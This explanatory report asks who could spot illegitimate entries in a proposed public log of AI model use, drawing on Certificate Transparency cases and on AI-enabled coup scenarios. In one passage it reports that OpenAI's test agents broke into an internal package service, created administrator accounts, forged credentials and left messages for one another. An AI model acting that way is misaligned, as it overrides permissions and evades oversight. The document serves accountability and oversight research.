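# Who would notice illegitimate entries in a public log of AI model use

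## What would a public log of AI use record, and why compare it with certificates?

An AI-use log is a proposed public record of uses of powerful AI models, with one entry for each use or batch of uses. The hope is that anyone who used such a model to try to seize political power would leave entries that someone outside the plot would notice. The idea borrows from Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs that has recorded websites' security certificates since 2013. CT helps because a website's owner can spot a certificate in the log that they never asked for. Even if an AI-use log were complete, unaltered and the same for every reader, someone would still have to recognise the bad entries, and it is less clear who could do that.

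### Certificates, authorities, logs and monitors

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a web certificate to confirm that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. The certificate is a small signed file that, according to Certificate Transparency's own guide, ties a domain (the site's name, such as example.com) to a public key, a number the browser uses to check that the site holds a matching secret key. Organizations called certificate authorities sign these files, and browsers accept a certificate from any authority on a fixed list. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, writes that there are hundreds of root authorities and calls each one a single point of failure. If one of them makes a mistake, cheats or is hacked, an impostor can get a certificate that browsers accept, and visitors to the site will see nothing wrong.

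Misissuance occurs when an authority issues a certificate for a domain or address without the holder's permission. In August 2011, attackers used a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. The certificate came from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* reports that DigiNotar had known of a breach in its systems for more than a month and had issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates. It adds that the full number may never be known because DigiNotar had no record of them all. The company was bankrupt by 20 September.

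CT adds a public step to the process. A site owner still requests a certificate from an authority, but the authority then sends a draft to one or more logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set period, typically up to 24 hours. The authority includes the timestamps in the finished certificate. Major browsers require two or three timestamps and reject certificates without them. The logs are append-only, meaning operators can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving a detectable trace.

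No step in that sequence checks whether a certificate is legitimate, so a log also accepts an impostor's certificate. According to *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, logs "do not themselves prevent misissuance", but they let interested parties detect it, particularly those named in the certificates.

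A monitor is a person or service that searches a public log for suspicious entries. Anyone can act as one. Commercial monitors mostly compare new entries with their customers' domain names and send an alert when one matches. As Treitz notes, deciding whether the certificate is rogue then depends on what the customer knows, and the customer knows whether they requested it. CT does not cover what happens next, but evidence from the logs can be damaging. For example, the logs exposed a number of rogue certificates from Symantec, once a large authority.

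The home page of Certificate Transparency (CT) lists domain owners, browsers and academics among those who read the logs, which show which authority issued which certificate, when, and for which domain. These few details are enough to detect misissuance because misissuance means issuing a certificate without permission. If a domain holder requests a certificate for a shop that cheats its customers, the certificate is still properly issued, and CT provides no grounds for objecting to it.

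### How a power grab might use AI

A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to gain or keep political power illegitimately. Such attempts have always needed helpers, and helpers sometimes refuse. Several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, which probably prevented something worse, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 post from the research organisation Forethought. Forethought's earlier report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could take the helpers' place. By advanced AI, it means systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that a developer could run in millions of copies.

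Two of their scenarios help in thinking about a log. In the executive coup, a head of state cites national security to bring all frontier AI development under a new government agency, and gains exclusive personal access to a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. His party wins landslide elections with finely tuned messages. He uses the systems to watch the population, bring selective lawsuits against opponents and carry out a cyber attack on critical infrastructure that is blamed on a foreign power. The attack gives him grounds to invoke emergency powers, and he eventually dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own.

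In the military coup scenario, the armed forces rely on AI for strategic advice, most of it from a single system. As tension with a foreign adversary rises, some high-ranking officers become convinced that the civilian government will ruin the country's security. These officers include the few people with clearance to use the most advanced hacking capabilities. They hack the advice system and use it to tell all personnel at once that the coup has broad military support and is virtually complete. They then occupy the key government buildings without serious opposition from anyone in the military.

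Both scenarios are illustrations, and in April 2025 Davidson and colleagues described the AI capabilities in them as far beyond those of any existing system. Nobody in either scenario steals access to the AI model, which matters for a log. The head of state has arranged to control it and the officers have clearances, and the break-in that comes later targets a different system.

Access of this kind is the main worry because power depends on what rivals have. Davidson and colleagues reason that different groups could still keep each other in check if everyone could use the same capabilities, but they expect access to narrow. Rising costs may leave fewer companies at the frontier, and fewer people inside each company may get to use the strongest models. A chief executive could cite productivity or legal risk to demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, and a head of state could cite national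 security. Employees would find either demand hard to refuse. Senior people can also direct computing power to their own projects, which is an advantage in itself because a model often gives better answers when it has more computing power.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern in *AI Behind Closed Doors* about internal deployment, where a developer makes a system available only within its own organisation. They think companies will probably use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as the systems run, and warn that power could build up undetected as a result. Governments are also gaining early access. Forethought cites a US executive order that will give at least some parts of the government frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

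Privileged access is access that ordinary users lack, whether to unreleased models, to models without safeguards or to very large amounts of computing power. A log built to catch power grabs could plausibly record only this access and leave out ordinary users' conversations.

### Logs for reviewers and a log for everyone

Several proposals for logging AI use already exist, and most are designed for a chosen reviewer. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to log how people use their systems, then review the patterns alongside context about each user's role and duties. They prefer patterns to single conversations because some misuse would be visible only across many sessions. Much of the preparation for a coup would look like legal activity such as lobbying, and searching for weak points in a computer system is also the first step in repairing them.

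They suggest tighter control of models without guardrails. Staff could use these models only through an interface that logs and monitors use, or only with permission from more than one person. They suggest allowing AI research that could serve good or bad ends by default, but logging it and later comparing it with the official duties of whoever did it. Work that needs a lot of computing would require more signatures. They concede that later review helps much only where a plotter needs many responses from the model. One bad response could be enough if AI systems control weapons.

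Forethought's 2026 post focuses on government. It favours requiring comprehensive logs of the US government's AI use, designating them as federal records, and automatically flagging suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or the courts that supervise foreign-intelligence surveillance. Companies are poorly placed to police this use because government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep the customer's data. The post also encourages outside groups to file freedom-of-information requests for usage logs. With federal-record status, the public could request log entries, but they would not be published automatically. Forethought expects outside scrutiny to be hardest for classified work.

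A reviewer inside a company or on a committee can look up the user's duties, ask questions and, under some of these proposals, read the transcripts, but a member of the public reading an AI-use log would see only what its designers thought safe to publish. Davidson and colleagues come closest to proposing a public log. They call for information on who is using AI, for what and with how much computing power. In high-stakes settings, they would share this information with trusted outsiders and publish redacted versions. They would publish everything if coup risk were the only consideration, but they accept that national security, the danger of misuse and trade secrets will sometimes rule that out.

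It is hard to know whether anyone runs such a public log today. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey from September, catalogues twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI at the point of use, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services. Fifteen of them rest on commercial technology already in production, but none of the twenty is a public log of use. This is fair evidence that the large providers do not offer one as a product, though someone else may be experimenting with one, since the survey covers only four vendors.

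### A specimen entry

The table below shows an invented entry. It records nearly everything about a use except the contents (the prompts, outputs and actions). These recorded facts are the metadata. The right-hand column compares each field with what the four providers' own logs hold, based on the May 2026 vendor documents that Ansari describes.

| Field | Specimen entry | Providers' logs, from Ansari |
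|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 March 2027, 14:00 to 18:00 UTC | Implied by request logs |
| Account | 0417 | Yes |
| Organisation | Office of the President | Yes, as customer identity |
| Model version | Frontier model 7.2, unreleased | In part: OpenAI sets usage limits per model |
| Safeguards | Off | Not described |
| Volume | 40,000 requests, 2 billion tokens | Yes, in tokens |
| Approval reference | AR-2291 | Not described |
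| Stated purpose | "Continuity planning" | Not described |
| Hash of contents | 9f3c…e1a7 | Not described |

In these fields, tokens are the fragments of words that providers count to measure text. "Safeguards off" means that the user had a version of the model without the usual training or filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. "Continuity planning" ordinarily means working out how a government would keep running through a war, an epidemic or a natural disaster, but someone preparing to rule by decree might well choose the same phrase.

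A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a longer text. Changing one letter of the text produces a different hash. Nobody can work back from the hash to the text, so publishing the hash reveals nothing useful about what the official asked. But if an investigator later obtains a supposed transcript, they can calculate its hash and check whether it matches the published one.

Providers already hold good records of who used a model and how much. All four tie requests to an authenticated account and return a token count with each one, listing reasoning tokens separately from those in the answer. Some also record the region that served the request, which the specimen leaves out. How long the records last depends on the provider and the contract. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, with options to exclude a customer's content or to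 retain nothing. Google always logs administrative changes, but customers have to switch on the logs that show who accessed data.

The provider and the customer read these records, which exist for billing, security and detecting abuse. The records lack the fields that bear most directly on legitimacy: who approved the use, the declared reason for it, and whether the model's safeguards were in place. Even the fields that exist may not apply to the case in the specimen, because Ansari covers services that providers sell to customers, not what a developer records about its own executives' use of an unreleased model.

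Proposals for new record-keeping fill some of the gaps. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sets out a common format in which every event carries a time, an actor, a model identifier and a link to the previous event, so that later tampering can be detected. The paper's working prototype records a hash of each request and each response. It also records human decisions as events, and each approval names the person who gave it, the reason and any conditions. The specimen fits this scheme closely, except that the scheme's approvals mostly cover a dataset, a model version or the scope of a rollout, while AR-2291 covers a single afternoon's work by a single account.

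Ojewale and colleagues designed their trail for auditors, who would have access to more detailed internal records. For organisations that refuse to share such records with each other, they suggest publishing a signed pointer to an entry and a few harmless fields, such as version identifiers and hashes. A public AI-use log would look much like this. They also caution that such a trail establishes the order of events, but people must still interpret what caused them and who was responsible.

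### Three kinds of illegitimate entry

Suppose the specimen entry appears in the log and something is wrong with it. The fault could be one of three kinds, and a reader would need different knowledge to notice each.

An unauthorised use is one that the account holder never made or the named approver never approved. In this example, the official who holds account 0417 might have been travelling on 9 March and run nothing, while a colleague used their credentials. Or the official might have run the requests, but the person named as approver in AR-2291 never gave that approval. In either case, the account holder or approver can say "that was not me" if they see the entry and either remember or have kept an authorisation record. This record is their own account of what they requested or approved, separate from the log. Misissuance is the same type of fault, and the comparison with certificates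 is strongest here.

In a procedural breach, someone with permission to use the model breaks a rule on how access is given. For example, the official is entitled to use the model and did use it, but the entry records only one approval, and the office's rules require two before anyone works with safeguards off. Davidson and colleagues recommend multi-party permission of this kind. A stranger could catch the breach from the entry alone, but only if the rule is public and the log has a field for each thing the rule requires.

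An improper purpose is harder to detect. The use is authorised and follows procedure, but it serves an illegitimate end. Suppose the official did run the requests and both approvals are genuine and on file, but the model was used to draft emergency decrees that would keep the president in office after a lost election, along with a list of judges to remove first. Every field in the entry is accurate, except arguably the stated purpose, "continuity planning", and even that is not quite a lie. No innocent party has a record that contradicts the entry. The metadata might still reveal something, but the plain meaning of the fields would not settle whether the purpose was legitimate.

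The scenarios from 2025 fall mostly under this last heading. The head of state in the executive coup would probably appear as an authorised user with his approvals in order, since he controls the agency that issues them. The officers in the military coup have clearances that make them permitted users, but if the rules for the hacking model required a second signature from outside their circle and they did not get one, their entries would also show a procedural breach.

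## How do domain owners recognise a certificate they never requested, and how often do they?

A domain owner recognises a certificate they never requested by comparing the public log with their own private record of the certificates they authorised. That record may be a database, a folder of invoices or one administrator's memory. If a certificate for the domain appears in the log but not in the owner's record, someone else probably obtained it, even if the log entry looks normal.

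Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, write that misissuance is hard to detect unless the people named in certificates get a concise view of what authorities have issued, because those people can tell a harmless certificate from a fraudulent one. Treitz and Künnemann also rely on the customer's knowledge to make that judgement, and they reach a similar result in a formal model. In their first model, which left out CT, identifying a cheating authority required an outside validator who was always online and whom every browser trusted. They call such a validator unrealistic and describe CT as a way to spread its work among many parties.

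### How Cloudflare matches log entries to its own orders

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites, monitors the public certificate logs and also orders certificates for its customers. It therefore has both the log entries and a record of its own orders, but it did not connect them until 2026. Yang and Nakarikanti explain in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that the company's alerting service emailed customers about every new certificate logged for their domains, with no way to identify the ones Cloudflare had just ordered.

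Most of the emails were therefore about routine renewals. One of Cloudflare's standard certificates can renew as often as every 60 days, or about six times a year, so a customer with 20 of them could receive about 120 renewal emails a year. One customer turned the alerts off on all their sites and wrote, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." Renewals will become more frequent, because the industry body that sets rules for certificate authorities has voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate to 47 days by 2029.

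To filter out its own orders, Cloudflare needed an identifier that both services could work out separately. A fingerprint of the certificate's contents seemed the obvious choice, but it arrives too late. The authority puts a draft in the log before it returns the finished certificate, so the alerting service would see the entry while the ordering service still had nothing to match it with. The public key exists from the start and stays the same in the request, the draft and the finished certificate. The method has four steps:

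1. Cloudflare generates a new public key and matching secret key for each order. Its ordering service hashes the public key and stores the result before the authority logs anything.
2. The authority submits the draft to a public log, with the public key inside it.
3. The alerting service reads the entry, hashes the key again and looks for the result in the ordering service's database.
4. If it finds a match, it suppresses the alert. If not, it emails the customer.

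An outsider would struggle to get past this check, because they would need a certificate containing one of Cloudflare's public keys and could not make a valid request for one without the matching secret key. But the check only shows that an order went through Cloudflare's system. An employee who misused that system, or a hacker who broke into it, could presumably create a stored hash for a certificate the customer never wanted, and the customer would not be alerted.

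The opposite error, a false alarm, is harmless but more common. Customers who buy a certificate elsewhere and upload it to Cloudflare still get an alert, because Cloudflare did not create the key. They then have to check the certificate against their own records.

Cloudflare has the alerts turned on for more than 650,000 customer domains, a large uptake for a service that began as a public trial in 2019. We cannot tell from this figure how many customers read the emails, and Yang and Nakarikanti do not say how many misissued certificates the alerts have uncovered.

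### Four conditions that make recognition possible

A domain owner can recognise a certificate they never requested, and respond to it, because four conditions hold: the entry names them, they have a full record of what they requested, nobody else may authorise a certificate for their domain, and a bad certificate harms them and they can act on it. An AI-use log would need someone in a similar position, so it helps to see what goes wrong when each condition fails.

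If an entry did not include a name, a monitor could not match the entry to a customer, and owners would have to look through all the entries themselves. Certificate authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day, according to Treitz and Künnemann.

The second condition is that the owner has a complete record of the certificates they requested. If the record has a gap, a certificate they did request can look like one they didn't, which produces a false alarm, as with the uploaded certificates. An owner who gets many false alarms may stop checking and then miss a certificate they never requested.

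A certificate is misissued if the domain holder did not permit it, and only the holder's permission counts. If someone else could also approve certificates for the domain, a certificate's absence from the owner's records would prove little. In practice, owners delegate this permission, as Cloudflare's customers did when they allowed the company to order certificates for them. They therefore could not explain the entries they saw from memory. Matching by public key solved this problem by including Cloudflare's records in the comparison. A large company whose departments each buy their own certificates would likewise have to combine its records.

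The last condition is that the owner has both a motive to look for such certificates and the power to act on them. An impostor with a valid certificate can read or alter what visitors send to the site, so the owner has a strong reason to look. An owner who finds one can ask the authority to revoke it and complain to the browser makers. Motive and power often don't coincide. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a review of log-based transparency systems, points out that the people a system harms have the greatest incentive to find its faults but often cannot detect or prove them.

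### Google and Symantec: an owner who was looking

All four conditions held in September 2015, when Google found a certificate for its own domain that it had not ordered. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Symantec's Thawte brand issued a draft certificate for google.com and www.google.com on 14 September. It was an "extended validation" certificate, which the authority is supposed to issue only after checking the applicant's legal identity. Chrome had required authorities to log certificates of this type since January. Google found the draft in the logs, knew that it had neither requested nor authorised it, and published its account on 18 September.

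One owner's discovery then helped other owners, because it gave investigators a reason to examine everything from the same authority. According to Sleevi's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Symantec responded with a report disclosing 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. TheDomains' *Google Upset With Symantec Over False Security Certificates* (2015), citing PCMag, reports that Google did its own search and found more than Symantec had first reported, and that Symantec found still more in a later audit.

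Google was an unusually powerful domain owner. It operated some of the logs and employed specialists in CT. It also made a browser that could refuse Symantec's certificates, and it gave Symantec an ultimatum that all its certificates must support CT from the following summer. A small business that found a bad certificate could complain but could not set terms for a certificate authority.

### jabber.ru: entries that nobody compared

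The operators of jabber.ru, a Russian instant-messaging service, could also recognise certificates they had not requested, but they found them only by accident. On 16 October 2023, an administrator connected to the service and saw a warning that its certificate had expired, although every certificate on the server was up to date.

*Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP* (ValdikSS, 2023) describes the investigation that followed. Someone had placed equipment between the users and the servers, inside the networks of two hosting companies in Germany. The equipment posed as jabber.ru, decrypted the traffic and passed it on. This required certificates that users' software would accept, and the interceptors had forgotten to renew one.

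The investigators then searched crt.sh, a free website for looking up certificates in the CT logs, and found six that jabber.ru's servers had never requested. The oldest dated from 18 April, 181 days before the warning. ValdikSS could confirm about 90 days of interception and thought it might have lasted six months. During that time the interceptors could have downloaded users' stored messages and contact lists, and sent messages in their names.

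CT had worked as designed. The entries named the domain, and the operators could check them against the script that ordered their genuine certificates, but nobody did so until something else went wrong. ValdikSS recommends an email alert service to catch such entries. Cost may have been an obstacle for a service like jabber.ru. The essay *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* notes that the main commercial alert service was probably too expensive for many sites, especially those run by volunteers, and calls for tools that alert owners only to certificates they did not request. Cloudflare's filter now leaves out alerts for certificates that Cloudflare itself orders.

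The essay also explains why the issuing authority, Let's Encrypt, would have seen nothing wrong. An authority usually checks that an applicant controls a domain by sending a test to the site, and someone who intercepts all the site's traffic can pass that test. Owners can guard against this by publishing a rule that lets only their own account at a named authority obtain certificates for the domain. Based on what the essay's author knew of the attack, such a rule would have blocked the jabber.ru certificates.

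A stranger reading the log would also have had little evidence that the certificates were false. They differed slightly from the real ones. Some covered jabber.ru or xmpp.ru, the service's other domain, but not their subdomains, and others combined the two domains in one certificate. Anyone could have noticed these differences by comparing them with earlier entries, but owners rearrange their certificates for ordinary reasons, and only the operators knew that they had not made these changes.

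ValdikSS believed that German police had ordered the interception and that it was lawful. The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* reports that neither the hosting companies nor the German government had confirmed or denied this at the time of publication. If ValdikSS was right, the operators would still have been correct to say that they never requested the certificates, but their records could not show whether a court or a police force had good grounds for the wiretap.

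### Do monitors show owners every entry?

Nobody can calculate how often owners recognise misissued certificates, because the total would have to include those no one has noticed. Researchers have measured whether monitors return every logged certificate for a given domain, which is a narrower question. The monitors' coverage matters even if a log is complete, because few owners read the logs directly.

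Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, found that reading the logs directly was already impractical for domain owners in 2018, because an owner would have had to download about 28 gigabytes of new entries a day from the smallest adequate set of logs. The researchers then searched five public monitors for the certificates of 1,000 popular websites. They had no complete list to check against, so they combined the results from all five and counted how many of those certificates each monitor had missed. The best monitor missed 12.6% and the worst missed 52.3%.

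The five monitors did much better on smaller sites, missing between 0.2% and 6.7% for a sample ranked between 500,000th and one millionth in popularity. A complete search is easier for these sites because they averaged fewer than nine certificates each, compared with nearly 400 for the popular sites.

*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a later study involving several of the same researchers, searched six monitors every day for 52 days in early 2020, using almost 4,000 domains. Each monitor left between 8.4% and 65.7% of the certificates out of at least one search that should have returned them, though many appeared later. At crt.sh, all the missing certificates appeared eventually, almost all of them within six days. Entrust Search took up to 51 days to return some certificates, and more than half a million others never appeared during the trial, mostly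 because it limited each search to 5,000 results.

An attacker could have exploited some of the faults. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so an owner who searched for www.facebook.com would not have found a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", even though it was in the public log. Browsers ignore case in domain names and would have accepted the certificate.

Andrew Ayer, who wrote Cert Spotter, one of the five monitors in the 2019 study, disputed the earlier results. When Kimura asked in a mailing-list discussion, *Reliability of Monitors* (2023), whether anyone had fixed the problem, Ayer replied that he saw no credible evidence of a serious one. He said the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results. Some of their "missing" certificates came from authorities that browsers do not trust, and others were drafts that his service left out because it returned the finished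 versions. When he asked for a valid certificate that was truly missing, they could not produce one.

Ayer sells the service he was defending, but the later data partly support him. Over the 52 days, Sun and colleagues found no certificate that Cert Spotter missed every time. Its shortfalls came from delays and searches that returned an error, from which a user can at least tell that something is missing. The high figures from 2019 therefore probably overstate how many certificates are never found, at least for the better monitors. Both sets of data are more than six years old. The safest conclusion is that an owner who relies on one monitor may learn of a certificate late and occasionally not at all, and that large organisations with many certificates face the greatest risk.

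### 1.1.1.1: strangers who noticed first

Cloudflare is one of those large organisations, and in 2025 outsiders found misissued certificates that it had overlooked. The certificates were for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of a free Cloudflare service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for the address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said its staff had entered the wrong address while testing their systems. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

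Cloudflare ran a monitor and had good reason to watch this address. It had both records it needed but was not comparing them. It blamed itself for three failures. Its alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. Where alerts did work, poor filtering left too many for staff to review by hand. Because there were so many alerts, Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its own domains. The second and third failures reflect the same alert fatigue that its customers complained of.

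The first public report appeared on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. Two people then sent reports through Cloudflare's official channel for security problems, but staff misjudged both. A message to a CT mailing list reached the right team on 3 September, and they replied within 34 minutes. Microsoft, whose software accepted Fina's certificates by default, was moving to block them by that evening. Fina had revoked nine of the twelve certificates before the reports, some within minutes of issuing them, but Cloudflare had heard nothing about it.

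The outsiders had no access to Cloudflare's records, so they must have judged the entries by other means. Anyone who knew the field could see several things wrong with the certificates. The famous address 1.1.1.1 belongs to Cloudflare, whose genuine certificate came from a different authority and named Cloudflare. The Fina certificates could carry the name of a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", in Zagreb. They also covered domains such as test11.hr, most of them unregistered. Industry rules require an authority to check that the applicant controls every domain on a certificate, which is impossible when a domain is unregistered.

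Outsiders could therefore check the entries against public facts and a public rule. Unlike an owner's check, this needs no private record and anyone can do it, but it works only if the entry contains something that visibly conflicts with what people already know or can look up. In the terms used earlier for AI logs, it is closer to spotting a procedural breach than an unauthorised use.

Detection by outsiders also gives a weaker result. The Hacker News post reported only a possible unauthorised issuance, because an outsider could not rule out a private arrangement between Cloudflare and Fina, however odd the certificates looked. Cloudflare knew what it had permitted, so it was able to confirm that the issuance was unauthorised.

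The discovery was also partly luck. Cloudflare notes that most software using this kind of lookup service does not require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left them out. The address's fame probably helped too. The same mistake with a small company's address might have gone unnoticed, even with "TEST D.D." in the entry.

Carelessness also made the Fina certificates easier to spot. The testers had no reason to disguise their work, so they used invented names. The people who intercepted jabber.ru had reason to make their certificates look ordinary, and they largely succeeded. Two incidents cannot establish a rate, but strangers will probably catch mistakes more readily than deliberate attacks, because an attacker who knows the log is public can fill in the fields carefully. The attacker cannot alter the owner's private record without breaking into it.

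## Does anyone hold a record that an illegitimate entry would contradict?

The account holder, a required second approver, the court or office that an entry cites, and the organisation that pays would each hold records that could contradict an illegitimate entry in an AI-use log. Together, they would catch most unauthorised uses and some procedural breaches. But if the right people approved a use for an improper purpose, their records would match the log, and the people harmed would usually have no records to compare with it.

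### Comparing the log with authorisation records

The comparison works like the one Cloudflare automated for certificates. It takes the logged uses that name a given party and flags any that the party does not have on file as requested or approved. Suppose the log shows account 0417 using the frontier model on 2, 9 and 16 March, but the official's own record lists only the 2nd and the 16th. The check flags only the specimen entry of 9 March.

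The two records need a common identifier. Cloudflare used the certificate's public key, which exists before the authority logs anything. For an AI use, the nearest equivalent is a hash of the request, which the official's software could calculate and store before sending the request. Ojewale and colleagues' prototype hashes requests and responses separately, so its request hash could serve as the identifier. The specimen has a single hash covering prompts and outputs, which the official's software could calculate only after the model had answered.

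Grouping many requests into one entry makes the check less precise. The specimen covers 40,000 requests over four hours. If a colleague borrowed the official's login that afternoon and added 500 more, L and A would both contain a use on 9 March and the check would flag nothing. To catch the extra requests, the official would also have to compare the log's count of 40,500 with the 40,000 counted by their own software.

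Suppose the office requires two current approvals before anyone works with safeguards off, and each approver keeps a file. The table shows four things that might have happened on 9 March.

| What happened | Official's record | First approver's file | Second approver's file | Does the check flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague used the official's login and invented an approval number | No match | No match | No match | Yes |
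| The official ran the model with one approval | Match | Match | No match | Yes |
| The official ran the model a week after both approvals expired | Match | Number matches, date does not | Number matches, date does not | Only if the approvers compare dates |
| The official ran the model with both approvals, to draft emergency decrees | Match | Match | Match | No |

The borrowed login is an unauthorised use, and all three records expose it. The missing approval and the expired approvals are procedural breaches, and the approvers' files can reveal both. Other breaches leave no gap in the files. For example, if the rules require two approvers from different departments but both came from the same department, each would still find the approval on file.

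The emergency decrees pass the check because an authorised use is in A and so cannot be in L \ A. Better record-keeping would not change this. The check can catch an improper purpose only if someone whose approval was required refuses and the plotter goes ahead anyway.

### Account holders and second approvers

Four conditions let a domain owner recognise a bad certificate. The next table shows whether they hold for each party who might check an AI-use log. "Target" means a person or institution the user is acting against.

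| Party | Does the entry identify them? | Do they have a full record? | Are they the only one who can authorise? | Does a bad entry harm them, and can they act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain owner, for certificates | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Account holder | Yes, by account | Yes, if their software keeps one | No | They may get the blame, and can complain |
| Second approver | Through the approval reference | Probably | No | They may get the blame, and can refuse approval |
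| Court or office cited | Only if the entry gives a reference | Yes, of its own orders | Only for its own orders | Little direct harm, but it can disown a false order |
| Payer | Yes, if it is the organisation shown | Of what it bought | No | It loses money, and can stop paying |
| Target | No | No, because they authorised nothing | No | They suffer most, and their power to act varies |

The account holder is the closest match to a domain owner. The official with account 0417 can find their own entries, knows what they ran, and has good reason to object if someone else used their login. This protects an innocent official whose account a plotter has used, but if the official is the plotter, their record will agree with the log.

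A plotter might also use an account that has no innocent holder. Something similar happened at OpenAI in June and July 2026, during tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking their own series of actions, such as running programs. The agents broke into Artifactory, a service on the company's research network that stores software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. No employee could have said "that was not me", because none had ever held these accounts. An organisation can recognise such accounts if it keeps a list of the ones it opened. For an AI-use log, someone outside the plotter's control would have to keep that list.

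Shared logins can also make illegitimate entries harder to notice. OpenAI had given many of its test runs the same Artifactory credentials, and agents used them to leave messages for one another. If several officials shared account 0417, none could tell from an entry alone whether a colleague had made the requests legitimately.

A second approver brings someone from outside the account into the check. Davidson and colleagues often propose requiring more than one signature. They suggest, for instance, that orders to military AI systems should pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several high-ranking officers, possibly with a judicial veto.

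With two required approvers, a use counts as authorised only if it appears in both their files. If A₁ and A₂ are the uses that each has approved, A becomes A₁ ∩ A₂, and the check flags any use that at least one of them did not approve. This can expose some improper purposes. An honest approver who learned of the emergency decrees would refuse to sign. The plotter would then have to give up or proceed without the signature, and proceeding would leave a procedural breach that the approver could recognise.

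A plotter could get around this by obtaining a genuine approval, whether by recruiting the second approver, pressuring them or appointing someone loyal to the post. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in the review of code used to build AI models, where two people might conspire to write and approve something harmful. For a centralised national AI project, they suggest that the legislature could be required to approve appointments to top positions and removals from them. A similar rule for second approvers would make it harder for a president to choose their own approver.

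Lying to the approver is probably easier than recruiting them. They can learn little from a form marked "continuity planning" unless they also see the prompts or know the project well. But the lie leaves evidence if the approver's file records what the official told them, because an investigator who later obtained the official's exchanges with the model could compare them with that description.

### Courts, offices and payers

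Some entries might cite an authority outside the user's office. For example, a police force could cite a court order allowing it to search a suspect's messages with AI. If the log gave the order's number, date and scope, a clerk could check them against the court's register of orders. A forged order would be missing from the register, and an expired one would have lapsed before the date of use. The court could catch these unauthorised claims of authority, as well as procedural breaches such as a search wider than the order allowed, if the entry recorded the search's scope.

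Someone has to do this checking. In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office audits law-enforcement requests for telecommunications data by inspecting a limited number of offices in person. Hicks suggests that log-based systems could make such audits larger and more efficient. A court's software could automatically compare every cited order with its register. This would matter because a forged order does the court little harm, so the court may have no strong reason to search for one.

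Checking a digital signature on the order would be quicker than asking the court, but less reliable. The agents at OpenAI obtained valid signatures for permissions that nobody had granted. On 26 June, an agent sent Artifactory a forged administrator credential with an invalid signature, and a software flaw caused Artifactory to return a new administrator credential with a valid signature. In July, agents extracted the signing key and used it to forge another credential, which the service accepted. A valid signature does not prove that an authorised person decided to sign, so the court should still compare signed orders with its own register.

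A plotter can obtain a genuine order by misleading a judge or finding a sympathetic one, and the entry would then match the register. They can also cite an approval from an office they control. AR-2291 may be an example, since nothing in the specimen entry shows that the approval came from outside the Office of the President. In Davidson and colleagues' executive coup scenario, the head of state controls the agency that grants access, so the agency would presumably confirm every reference. An approval reference would help only if it led to an institution that the user did not control.

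The organisation that pays has contracts, budgets and invoices. The invoices add little, because the provider probably calculates them from the same usage records that supply the log, so they would match the log even if a thief had made the requests. The payer would have to compare the log with its contracts and budgets. If the office had budgeted for 500 million tokens in March, the specimen entry, which records 2 billion in one afternoon, would give the finance department a clear discrepancy to investigate. The department might uncover a stolen login or an official who had exceeded a spending limit.

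A check against budget records depends on the amount spent. A plotter could stay within the budget or hide the spending in a classified one. The developer's own executives could use an unreleased model without being invoiced. A legitimate budget for "continuity planning" would cover drafting emergency decrees as well as flood plans.

### When the authoriser is the suspect

Only a domain's owner can authorise a certificate for it, and the owner is harmed when someone obtains one without permission. The owner therefore has both the relevant record and the strongest reason to check it. In a power grab, the president, a chief executive or their appointees may authorise the AI use, while the harm falls on judges, opposition parties, voters or the legislature.

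This is a serious weakness, because the people best placed to authorise a use are also the main suspects. Davidson and colleagues consider insiders, especially senior executives, the most significant threat to AI projects' security, and conclude that security measures must withstand even the most senior staff. A log that relied on those staff to report illegitimate entries would fail this requirement.

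The victims, by contrast, have authorised nothing, so A is empty for them. If a victim such as a judge ran the check on the whole log, L \ A would equal L, and the judge would flag every use in the country. Narrowing L to uses that concern the judge would help, but the entries do not record whom a use concerns.

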